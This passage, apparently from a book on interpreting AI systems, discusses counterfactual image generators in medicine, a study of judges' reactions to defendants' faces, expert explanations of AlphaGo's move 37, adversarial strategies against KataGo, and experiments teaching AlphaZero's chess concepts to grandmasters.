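Lang and colleagues applied a generator of this type, StylEx, to photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. They aimed to isolate individual features associated with demographics or with diseases elsewhere in the body. According to the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, they trained a classifier and then the generator, used software to find and display the most important visual attributes, and formed hypotheses about what those attributes meant. The altered pictures are more informative than a saliency map because a viewer sees the change itself. They should also help to expose shortcuts. If a retinal model did respond to traces of mascara, and the generator could draw them, the traces ought to appear in the altered pictures.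 According to the review, StylEx cannot establish causes, and social factors can complicate the interpretation.

Newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in small steps. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses them to make retinal images that show, for example, how a healthy person's eye would have looked if the classifier had called it diseased. Its examples are diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. Ophthalmologists know what these diseases look like, so they can judge whether an altered image makes sense, but they can't do this for an eye altered from male to female. The image might show them the difference for the first time, and they would need some other way to check it.

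### Mug shots and jailing decisions

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan applied this method to decisions by human judges. They built a model, named a feature it relied on, and then tested whether the name was right. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or commit another offence. The researchers collected records of more than 50,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, including the judges' decisions and the defendants' mug shots. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

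A network trained to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone reached an AUC of 0.625. A model that also had the charge, the criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the photograph alone achieved 0.125 of the full model's 0.280 improvement over chance, or 45%. By R², the full model explained only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions, and the photograph alone explained 3%, or 27% of what the full model explained. The paper's claim that the face accounts for "up to half of the predictable variation" rests on the AUC comparison.

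The effect is still large. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predicted detention risk 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether judges were using faces as a clue to real risk. They calculated how closely the network's predictions would have to track new arrests for this to explain the judges' behaviour, and found that the actual relationship was only about half as strong. They tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. The data on new arrests cover only defendants whom judges released, so the conclusion depends on some assumptions about the rest.

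To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used their generator to morph artificial mug shots so that the predicted chance of detention changed, for example from 13% to 41%. They first tried the method on age. Participants shown pairs of faces morphed by age picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So people could recover a known feature from the pictures without a hint.

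Then 54 participants each saw 50 pairs of faces morphed to differ in predicted detention, guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. By comparison, people who had practised on pairs of real mug shots picked the defendant whom the judge had jailed only 51.4% of the time. When asked what differed between the morphed faces, nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked.

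The researchers repeated the procedure to find a second feature. They trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it could not rely on either, and then made new morphs. This time about 22% of the comments described a wider or fuller face, which the researchers labelled "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced.

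Both features are ordinary, but the legal staff who might have known about them did not. When the researchers asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, none mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. The staff predicted decisions from mug shots about as well as the network did, but they seemed to use largely different information.

The two named features explain only a small part of what the network does. The table shows how much of the variation in its predictions the named features explain as more are added to the list.

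| Named features | Share of the network's predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Sex | 19.5% |
| Adding age, race and skin tone | 20.4% |
| Adding attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness | 22.0% |
| Adding people's own guesses about whom the judge jailed | 22.3% |
| Adding "well-groomed" | 23.6% |
| Adding "heavy-faced" | 27.3% |

The two newly named features add 5 percentage points, nearly twice as much as all the other features apart from sex. About 73% of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may be error in the network's predictions, unrelated to judges. But error can't explain all of it, because the network still predicts the judges' decisions after the researchers account for every named feature. The coefficient for this relationship falls only from 0.70 to 0.58.

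### Testing whether a name is right

People asked how two pictures differ will nearly always name something. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this to the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. If the researchers themselves had looked at the morphs and come up with "well-groomed", nobody could tell whether the idea came from the network or from their own imagination.

The researchers took several precautions. People who were not researchers named the features. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the comments into categories of their own, and they agreed far more often than they would have by chance. A separate group of 343 people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings were related to both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions. The researchers also left about 19,000 cases unexamined until the journal had accepted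 the paper, and the main results held in those cases too.

The ratings are a weak point. Two people's ratings of the same face for grooming had a correlation of only 0.14, so raters understood "well-groomed" rather differently. Averaging about ten ratings per face reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the table probably understates how much grooming matters. Even if both features contributed twice as much as measured, most of the network's behaviour would still be unexplained.

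A correlation doesn't prove that judges react to grooming itself. The researchers checked whether grooming and facial fullness were proxies for drug use, poor mental health or poverty, and they did not appear to be. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed participants invented criminal records paired with faces randomly morphed to look more or less groomed, or more or less full. Participants chose to jail people with less groomed or less full faces more often. This makes a causal effect more plausible, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

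The retinal research has not met the same standard. Dieck and colleagues chose the vessel angle themselves and reported its correlation with people's sex, not with the network's score. Yamashita's group tested their formula on held-out eyes, but they too compared it with sex. A better test would alter only the vessel angle in a realistic retinal image and measure how much the network's score changes. If the score barely changes, the angle differs between men and women but is a poor explanation of the network's answer.

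Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce wholly new concepts, because a person must supply the words. For example, they discovered that being well-groomed helps to predict who goes to jail, but people already knew what "well-groomed" meant. If part of the unexplained 73% comes from something nobody has a concept for, participants would either miss it or give it the nearest familiar name. The wrong name would be harder to detect than the omission, because a name that is nearly right would still correlate with the network's output.

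## How experts reconstruct the reasons for superhuman moves and proofs

Nobody who studied the retinal models could tell men's eyes from women's beforehand. Champions are better placed to interpret board game programs, because they have spent their lives on the same task and can study one move for months. An expert reconstruction is the set of reasons that such specialists work out afterwards for a machine's judgment. The best-known example concerns a Go move from March 2016.

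### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. Stones of the same color that are connected along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles.

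AlphaGo played Black in the second game. On move 37, it placed a stone on the right side of the board, halfway up and on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a lone white stone on the fourth line. Players call this a shoulder hit. The opponent usually extends along the edge and gains territory there, while the attacker gains strength facing the centre. Professionals made this exchange closer to the edge, where it gives the opponent less territory, and on the fifth line it seemed to give White far too much.

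One of the English-language commentators thought move 37 was a mistake. A Go player recalls in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* that another commentator, the professional Michael Redmond, put the stone on his display board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), he had gone out to smoke before the stone appeared, although press reports said he left the room in shock.

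After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. So the figure means that people rarely play such a move, though they can find one.

### The reasons professionals gave

Explanations appeared within hours. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) connected move 37 to Black's moves 15 and 29. Move 15 was a peep, which threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo played it much sooner than professionals would. In Kierulf's reading, moves 29 and 37 made the early peep work, and Black even ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

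Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. In a later commentary, quoted in *Learning to Play*, he compared Black's position to an "invisible net". It is part of a set of commentaries DeepMind published in September 2016, in which Fan and two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, analysed all five games. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that they could also draw on AlphaGo's own running assessments.

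Those assessments count against the idea that AlphaGo had been preparing the move. When Fan examined the data, he found that just a few moves earlier the program had not been considering it. It found the move only after White's 36th. Kierulf may still be right that the new stone made moves 15 and 29 more valuable, which would be a good reason to play it, but that would not show that AlphaGo played move 15 with this in mind. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), someone who followed the game recalls spending an hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan could be, though the program may not have had one.

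The main developer of KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays at superhuman strength, says in the online discussion that move 37 hardly changes modern programs' assessment of the position, that Lee's reply was fine, and that Black had other moves about as good. If he is right, there may be no strategic reason for playing there rather than somewhere else, since a tiny difference between two estimates could have settled the choice. He also doubts that anyone could usefully explain the move in words, because it depends on a general sense of which positions are preferable.

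### How a network and a search choose a move

AlphaGo combines two trained networks with a search. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that the policy network gives each legal move a probability, which narrows down the moves to consider, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search tries out thousands of continuations and keeps a running average of how well each first move turns out.

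Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) give the rule for choosing which move to try next in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

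Suppose c is 1 and there are only two candidates. Move A has a probability of 0.60 and an average result of 0.50 after 50 tries. Move B has a probability of 0.01 and an average result of 0.56 after 4 tries. A scores 0.50 + 0.60 × √54 / 51, or about 0.59, and B scores about 0.57, so the search tries A again. If A's average is still 0.50 after 99 tries, its score has dropped to about 0.56 while B's has risen to about 0.58, so the search tries B. If B keeps doing well, it will eventually overtake A.

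Search can therefore select a move that the network rated unlikely if the move leads to good results in the search. AlphaGo may have chosen move 37 this way, if the network guiding its search also rated the move a 1-in-10,000 choice. A recent KataGo network gives the same move a probability of about 25% before any search, according to KataGo's developer. AlphaGo may have needed search to find a move that KataGo's network suggests without it, so the same move can have different causes in different programs.

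The full reason for a move is a tree of variations with a numerical evaluation at the end of each branch. Some trees are small enough for a person to follow, as when one capture forces another and wins a piece. Schut and colleagues present one of AlphaZero's chess plans this way, starting from a queen move. They also warn that interpreting a machine's games through human concepts introduces bias. One grandmaster in their study suggested the same pawn advance that AlphaZero played but missed further points in AlphaZero's calculation, so choosing the same move doesn't show that a person and a machine had the same reasons.

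The search tree would explain less about move 37. KataGo's developer thinks that the likely continuations are fairly obvious and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will turn out to be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. The value network makes that judgment in a single calculation, and a list of variations doesn't explain it.

### What players took from the programs

If experts correctly worked out why superhuman programs play as they do, their own play should have improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. Decisions became significantly better after such programs arrived. Previously unrecorded moves also became more frequent and were associated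 with higher decision quality than they had been before.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon tradition and explore. The findings also fit a simpler explanation, that players memorised moves from a computer. Such a move would count as new the first time it appeared in a professional game, and it would score well because another strong program evaluated it.

Other records support the simpler reading, that players are imitating the programs, for the opening. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that after 2016 players' agreement with programs' preferred moves rose sharply in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports the same pattern. Openings recur, so players can memorize them, while a position at move 120 is usually new. Someone who had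 grasped a general principle should be able to use it there too. The smaller rise later in the game may reflect some understanding, but most of the increase is in the opening, where imitation is easiest.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professional Go players' moves with a program's before AlphaGo beat Lee, between that match and the release of open-source programs in October 2017, and after that release. Players drew closer to the program's level mainly in the last period, when they could see win estimates and variations for any position they chose. In the year and a half between the match and the release, they had AlphaGo's published games and experts' commentaries, but they seem to have learned much less from these.

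Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), looked for changes that simple copying would not produce. They measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each area, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions changed together. They then linked areas whose predictions changed together and reduced the pattern of links to one number (the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths). A high number means that one move can affect the fate of many groups at once.

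Go professionals have played more interdependent positions since 2016 than they did in 2000–2015, and on this measure they are now close to a strong program. This looks like a change in how they handle the whole board. They haven't simply copied where computers put their stones. Compared with earlier professionals, they play slightly nearer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas the mixed group of tournament programs in the study does the opposite.

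But the rise started after 2008, years before AlphaGo, when much weaker programs were appearing. Random moves also produce very high scores, so a complicated position isn't by itself a sign of skill. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals' error rate in balanced positions climbs through the late middle game, while the tournament programs' stays low. Players may have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to manage them equally well.

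The evidence from chess is thinner. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022) claim that "at least" Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), a blog post that reprints their abstract, lists a few of these ideas, mainly that advancing the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, is often better than players had thought. According to the post, probably little of Carlsen's unbeaten year in 2019 came from AlphaZero, and the overall gain was small compared with, say, better endgame practice. The post also notes that plenty of weak players had always liked pushing that pawn, though perhaps for the wrong reasons, which a game record would not show.

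Game results are even less informative than moves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million chess games and found that the share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28% after a strong free engine began using neural networks in September 2020. Stronger players draw more often, so the rise suggests that players improved overall. But the pandemic interrupted tournaments at the same time, and the study had no data on the moves or on who used an engine.

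Copying has limits in practice. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation of a position is often of little use to a person because keeping the advantage requires a precise sequence of further moves. The Go player who described Redmond's reaction says that some opening variations have vanished at his amateur level because players have been told they are bad, though he and his opponents lack the skill to see why.

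### Losing to strategies an amateur could beat

Champions who explain a program's move usually assume that the program has their own concepts in a more refined form. For example, a commentator might say that AlphaGo left a group alone because it knew the group was safe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) gave a reason to doubt this assumption in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs can easily beat this program because it plays ordinary Go badly.

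The most effective strategy found by a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo is to let KataGo build a group in the shape of a closed ring and then surround it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained programs on hand-made positions of this kind, trained them against a series of new attackers, and used a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers defeated every version, mostly with other forms of the ring.

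A beginner who knows the capture rule can count the empty points beside a ring of stones. KataGo sometimes misjudges whether such a ring is safe, so it must be using something other than the beginner's concept, even though the two agree in nearly every normal game. Its superhuman results come from positions like those in its training, where the difference rarely matters.

Chess programs have comparable gaps. In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break through, and people can often see that no progress is possible. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites tests in which a leading neural-network program failed to solve some fortress positions even after a million simulations. KataGo's developer says that professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best Go programs in sharp fights, but never beat them through better general judgment. Because of such gaps,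 a reason that makes sense to a champion needs separate evidence before anyone attributes it to the program. The gaps don't show that the experts misread move 37, which depends on the kind of judgment at which Go programs are strongest.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof differs from a Go move in that anyone with the right software can confirm it is correct. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes each step in a formal language, and a program checks that the step follows from earlier ones. People still have to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem they care about, but they don't have to follow the proof.

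In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, so a reader can be confident that those theorems are true before anyone has understood why. OpenAI cautioned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A puzzle in Asvin G.'s essay *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* shows how a proof may leave out the reason its result is true. The task is to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A program could prove this impossible by trying every arrangement and recording that each one fails, but someone could check the whole record and still not know why the dominoes never fit. The usual explanation is that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers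 one of each. This explanation also works for a ten-by-ten board, for which the program would have to start again.

Asvin G. calls colour an explicit concept in this puzzle because it lets the solver count colours, a step that did not exist when the solver could only place dominoes. AlphaGo's policy network contains only implicit concepts, which change the order in which the search explores moves but add no new kind of step. He argues that implicit concepts are enough for any single game of Go, whereas a hard mathematical problem can require a concept that nobody has yet. In his view, systems such as AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, keep a fixed stock of concepts while they work on a problem. Mathematicians can test that view on the October manuscripts. If one of them contains a new definition that other people then use to prove new theorems, the model has produced a concept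 that transfers to people.

Reconstructed reasons are easier to check in mathematics than in Go. A mathematician who finds a short argument inside a long machine proof can have the short argument checked separately. If it passes, it is a valid reason for the theorem, whether or not the model reached the result that way. A Go commentator has no equivalent check, since nobody can prove that AlphaGo's move 37 was the best move.

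### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, a 2017 article for DeepMind, Baker and Fan often explain the program's choices by influence, the effect that stones have on the area around them. They describe one game in which AlphaGo let White take three corners in return for influence across the board. In another, it played six stones along the second line, which gave White influence in exchange for four points of territory. They explain that the value of influence depends on context. This is probably true, but an explanation that fits both choices can't predict either.

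Experts have a testable explanation for why AlphaGo's early corner invasions work. Players had long known how to invade a corner early by placing a stone on its 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, but they avoided it because the textbook sequence gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that sequence. If this is why the invasion works, putting the exchanges back should lower a strong program's estimate of the position, which anyone can check with KataGo.

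The same approach could test Kierulf's explanation of move 37. Someone could change the position so that moves 15 and 29 no longer benefit from the shoulder hit, keep KataGo's score estimate about the same, and run the program again. If it still chose the shoulder hit, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) makes a related comparison between move 37 and KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. A good reason should apply to the move the program chose and not to the alternatives.

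According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played move 37 exactly where AlphaGo did. This is encouraging evidence that the move was good, but little evidence of why AlphaGo chose it, because KataGo is a different program and may choose the same move for different reasons.

Predicting moves is a harder test of an explanation. The person who started the online discussion wanted an explanation that would let him look at a series of similar boards, decide whether a move like 37 was a good idea on each, and point to the right spot. An experimenter could give a proposed reason to one group of players but not to another, and compare how often each group predicts the program's choice in new positions. The second group is needed because strong players would guess many of the moves anyway.

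Agreement among experts is evidence for a reason only if they reach it separately. Fan, Gu and Zhou wrote their commentary together, already knowing that AlphaGo had won. A fairer trial would ask professionals individually for their reasons before they learned the result. Someone unfamiliar with the program's data would then compare the answers, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan's assistants sorted comments about faces. Even then, professionals who learned from the same textbooks could agree on a wrong reason, so the reasons would still need to be tested against the program's choices.

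Some players might predict a program's moves well without being able to explain them. KataGo's developer thinks that if today's professionals have a better feel for moves like AlphaGo's move 37, they got it mostly from practicing with programs and from the style of play that followed, and could put little of it into words.

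## Experiments that teach machine concepts to people

Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, but nobody controlled what each player studied, so it is hard to say which ideas came from the programs. In an experiment, researchers can choose a specific concept, test people on problems that call for it, show them worked examples, and test them again on new problems. Schut and colleagues tested four of the world's best chess players this way, using concepts the researchers had found inside AlphaZero. Delavari and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eye doctors and untrained volunteers, who tried to learn how men's retinas differ from women's.

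### Finding a concept without a name for it

Before AlphaZero plays a move, it searches through possible continuations and selects one line of play over many others. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is usually a reason for this preference: the selected line may increase something useful, such as the activity of White's pieces, or prevent something harmful, such as the loss of a piece. When two lines have nearly the same estimated value, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers excluded such pairs.

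For the other pairs, they looked for a concept vector that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of the network's internal numbers t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the list at the same point in a rejected line. The problem is to find the vector v that will

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

where d is the number of internal numbers in the layer, T is the length of the line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the preferred line avoids something instead of increasing it, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum of the absolute values tends to make most entries of v exactly zero. This is how the researchers put into mathematics their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

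A vector of zeros meets these conditions as written and is the smallest possible vector, so a useful version has to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin, such as 1. Suppose a network has only three internal numbers, which are (3, 2, 1) and then (4, 1, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 1) along the rejected one. The first number is higher by 2 in the preferred line at both steps. The second is higher at the first step and lower at the second, and the third is equal at the first step and higher at the second. Measured by the sum of its entries' absolute values, the smallest vector that gives a lead of at least 1 at both steps is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number.

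A real layer is much larger. One of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers, so a huge number of vectors can satisfy the conditions from a single pair of lines. To narrow the choice, they added conditions from rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one after one move, after two moves, and so on.

They also chose positions that were likely to reveal something new. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move, because whatever the stronger version used there must have come late in training.

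To choose the layers, the researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the network's internal values covered. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. For the raw board positions, they were 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied on the board. This comparison is suggestive but crude, because a direction counts in full even if the games barely use it.

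### Two filters

The search produces many vectors, most of them uninteresting. Some represent ideas that chess players already have, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors twice before showing anything to a person.

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps another player, here an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each vector, the researchers collected positions that meet its conditions, which they call prototypes. They chose the most recent earlier version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This version could play chess but apparently lacked the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes, adjusting its settings so that its probabilities for each move came closer to the finished program's, and tested it on the rest. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

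The concepts that survived were easy for a machine to learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the test positions that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students taught with prototypes also did better on the random positions, which were unrelated to the concept. So the prototypes were better lessons in general, and part of the gain may have had little to do with the concept. The same may be true for the human players.

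The novelty filter keeps concepts that can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers approximated each concept's vector as a mixture of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then as a mixture of the same number of directions from grandmasters' games. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. A concept passed only if its score was above zero for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter, so about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates would survive both.

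This score measures what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what humans know. It would count an idea as novel even if grandmasters understood it but rarely used it because it was too difficult to carry out under time pressure. Schut and colleagues chose the measure to avoid arguing about whether a chess idea is new, and they admit that almost any complex idea is related to some familiar one.

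### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

All four players in the trial hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles with the continuation AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to learn each concept from four unlabelled examples.

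| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal article prints the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the 6-point gain it gives for that player and the 44% in the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues. Added together, the four players' scores rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson to 24 of 52 (46%) after it.

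Everyone improved, but the trial is too small for that to be strong evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. (The standard error is roughly how far such an average would stray by chance.) With those figures, there would be little doubt that the gain was real. However, the standard error does not fit the other results in the same article. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. With a total gain of 11 puzzles, changes like these can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The evidence is weaker still if we count only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, the ten concepts that changed would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

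Puzzle difficulty is a large source of chance variation. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which is fair on average, but with only four puzzles per test, one test can easily be harder than the other. Suppose a player can solve exactly four of the eight puzzles for a concept and learns nothing between the tests. Of the 70 ways to divide the puzzles into two sets of four, 17 would give the player a score at least two higher on the second test, and another 17 would give a score at least two lower. Bad luck may well explain why scores fell on two concepts, though the article also raises overthinking as a possibility. If luck does explain those declines, it could also explain some of the eight gains.

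There was also no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for stranger moves. They think this less likely with players of this standard, who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but the first player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 after seeing 12 solutions, and being told "the obvious move is wrong" might have helped even a champion. A control group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. If they improved as much, the benefit would have come from the general lesson to look for less obvious moves. The researchers couldn't compare the players even informally, because each had a different set of concepts. They preferred to try more concepts, since they couldn't know beforehand which ones people would be able to learn.

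The trial counted a puzzle as solved when the player's solution matched AlphaZero's, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is not the same as skill at chess. A different move of about the same strength would be marked wrong, and a player who learned to imitate AlphaZero's style would score higher without necessarily playing better. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is usually a sensible standard, but measuring improvement in chess would require games or an independent judgment of each move.

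### A queen for a knight and a bishop

The puzzles were hard for the players. For example, the grandmaster who worked on one concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the later four. Schut and colleagues describe two of these puzzles in detail.

In one of them, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

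Several moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White gets no quick checkmate and goes on bringing pieces into play, but is better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. So the bishop's detour makes sense only to someone who already has the queen sacrifice in mind.

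In the other puzzle, White moves the queen to d2, partly to prepare a pawn advance to b4, where Black can capture the pawn. The pawn stands in front of White's king, and players normally keep such pawns on their starting squares. The grandmaster had not found this plan and called it "not natural". After seeing AlphaZero's line, however, the grandmaster explained the queen move well, noting which squares it guarded and how it would help when the pawn advanced.

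Each solution is fairly easy to follow, but what the two have in common is harder to say. Both start with a quiet move and lead to an unusual long-term sacrifice, but so do many chess plans, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what makes these two examples of one distinct concept. To try to clarify this, they drew a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones that people have named. The graph connected this concept with space, which is roughly how much of the board a side controls. Knowing this helps a beginner a little, but not enough to solve the puzzles.

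Of the remaining five concepts, three showed no gain and two showed a loss. Schut and colleagues say that concepts may differ in how teachable they are to people, even though all of them had passed the test with a machine student. Four puzzles per test are too few to distinguish a concept that a grandmaster can't learn from one that came with hard puzzles. Repeating the trial on those five concepts, with more puzzles and several players on each, would help to separate the two explanations.

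### New concepts or a new weighting of old ones

McGrath and colleagues found a good deal of ordinary human chess knowledge in AlphaZero, even though it learned chess from scratch. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the same time as many human concepts became readable from its internal numbers. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* describes engines that learn this way as fascinating because, without human biases, they might approach the game very differently. A program that has learned so many familiar concepts could be original mostly in how it combines them.

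The grandmasters' puzzles support this reading. Every strong player knows that provoking a pawn into advancing can help, and that a queen is sometimes worth giving up. Schut and colleagues make the same point about the ideas behind the bishop move. The grandmaster was surprised that these ideas belonged together in that position. The researchers conjecture that people learn through experience which ideas are relevant to which kinds of position, and so stop considering the others. AlphaZero formed its own connections between positions and ideas, including some that people would rule out.

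If that is right, the players may have learned no new concept and only become more willing to consider moves they used to dismiss. In a weighted sum, this would change some of the weights without adding any new terms. The change could still be valuable, and it may even be harder to teach than a new concept, since a player has to unlearn a habit that is nearly always good.

One reply is that a combination of familiar ideas can itself be a concept. A fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, consists entirely of things a beginner already knows, yet learning about forks makes beginners much better. Schut and colleagues also point out that any description in words will make a new idea sound like old ones, because the words already have meanings. By their definition, a combination is a concept if it can be taught as a unit and then helps with new problems, even if all its parts are familiar.

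An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by teaching some players one of AlphaZero's concepts and other players another, then testing everyone on both. If each group improved mainly on the concept it was taught, the players would have learned something specific. Equal improvement on both concepts would mean they had learned to distrust their first instinct, which is useful but isn't thirteen different concepts. The machine students' results look like a mixture, since those students also improved on random positions. The human data don't support even a guess, because there were only four players and each had separate puzzles.

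### Fourteen guesses about the eye

Delavari and colleagues taught people something they could state in words. Their method is closer to ordinary science than to the work with AlphaZero's vectors, and they treat the pictures a network produces as a source of guesses that may be wrong.

The researchers started with 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, 3,146 from a public collection and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. They trained a network on about 70% of them to classify the person's sex, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. On unseen photographs, the network reached an AUC of 0.658 for the public collection and 0.728 for the hospital's. A network trained on the same photographs with the labels shuffled did no better than chance.

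The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to a lesser extent, the fovea. They also had software alter photographs to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. The male versions acquired thick tubes that looked like extra blood vessels, and their discs had sharper edges. The disc faded in the female versions. The researchers used these pictures to come up with 14 guesses they could check by measuring photographs, such as that men's vessels have more branches or that men's discs are brighter.

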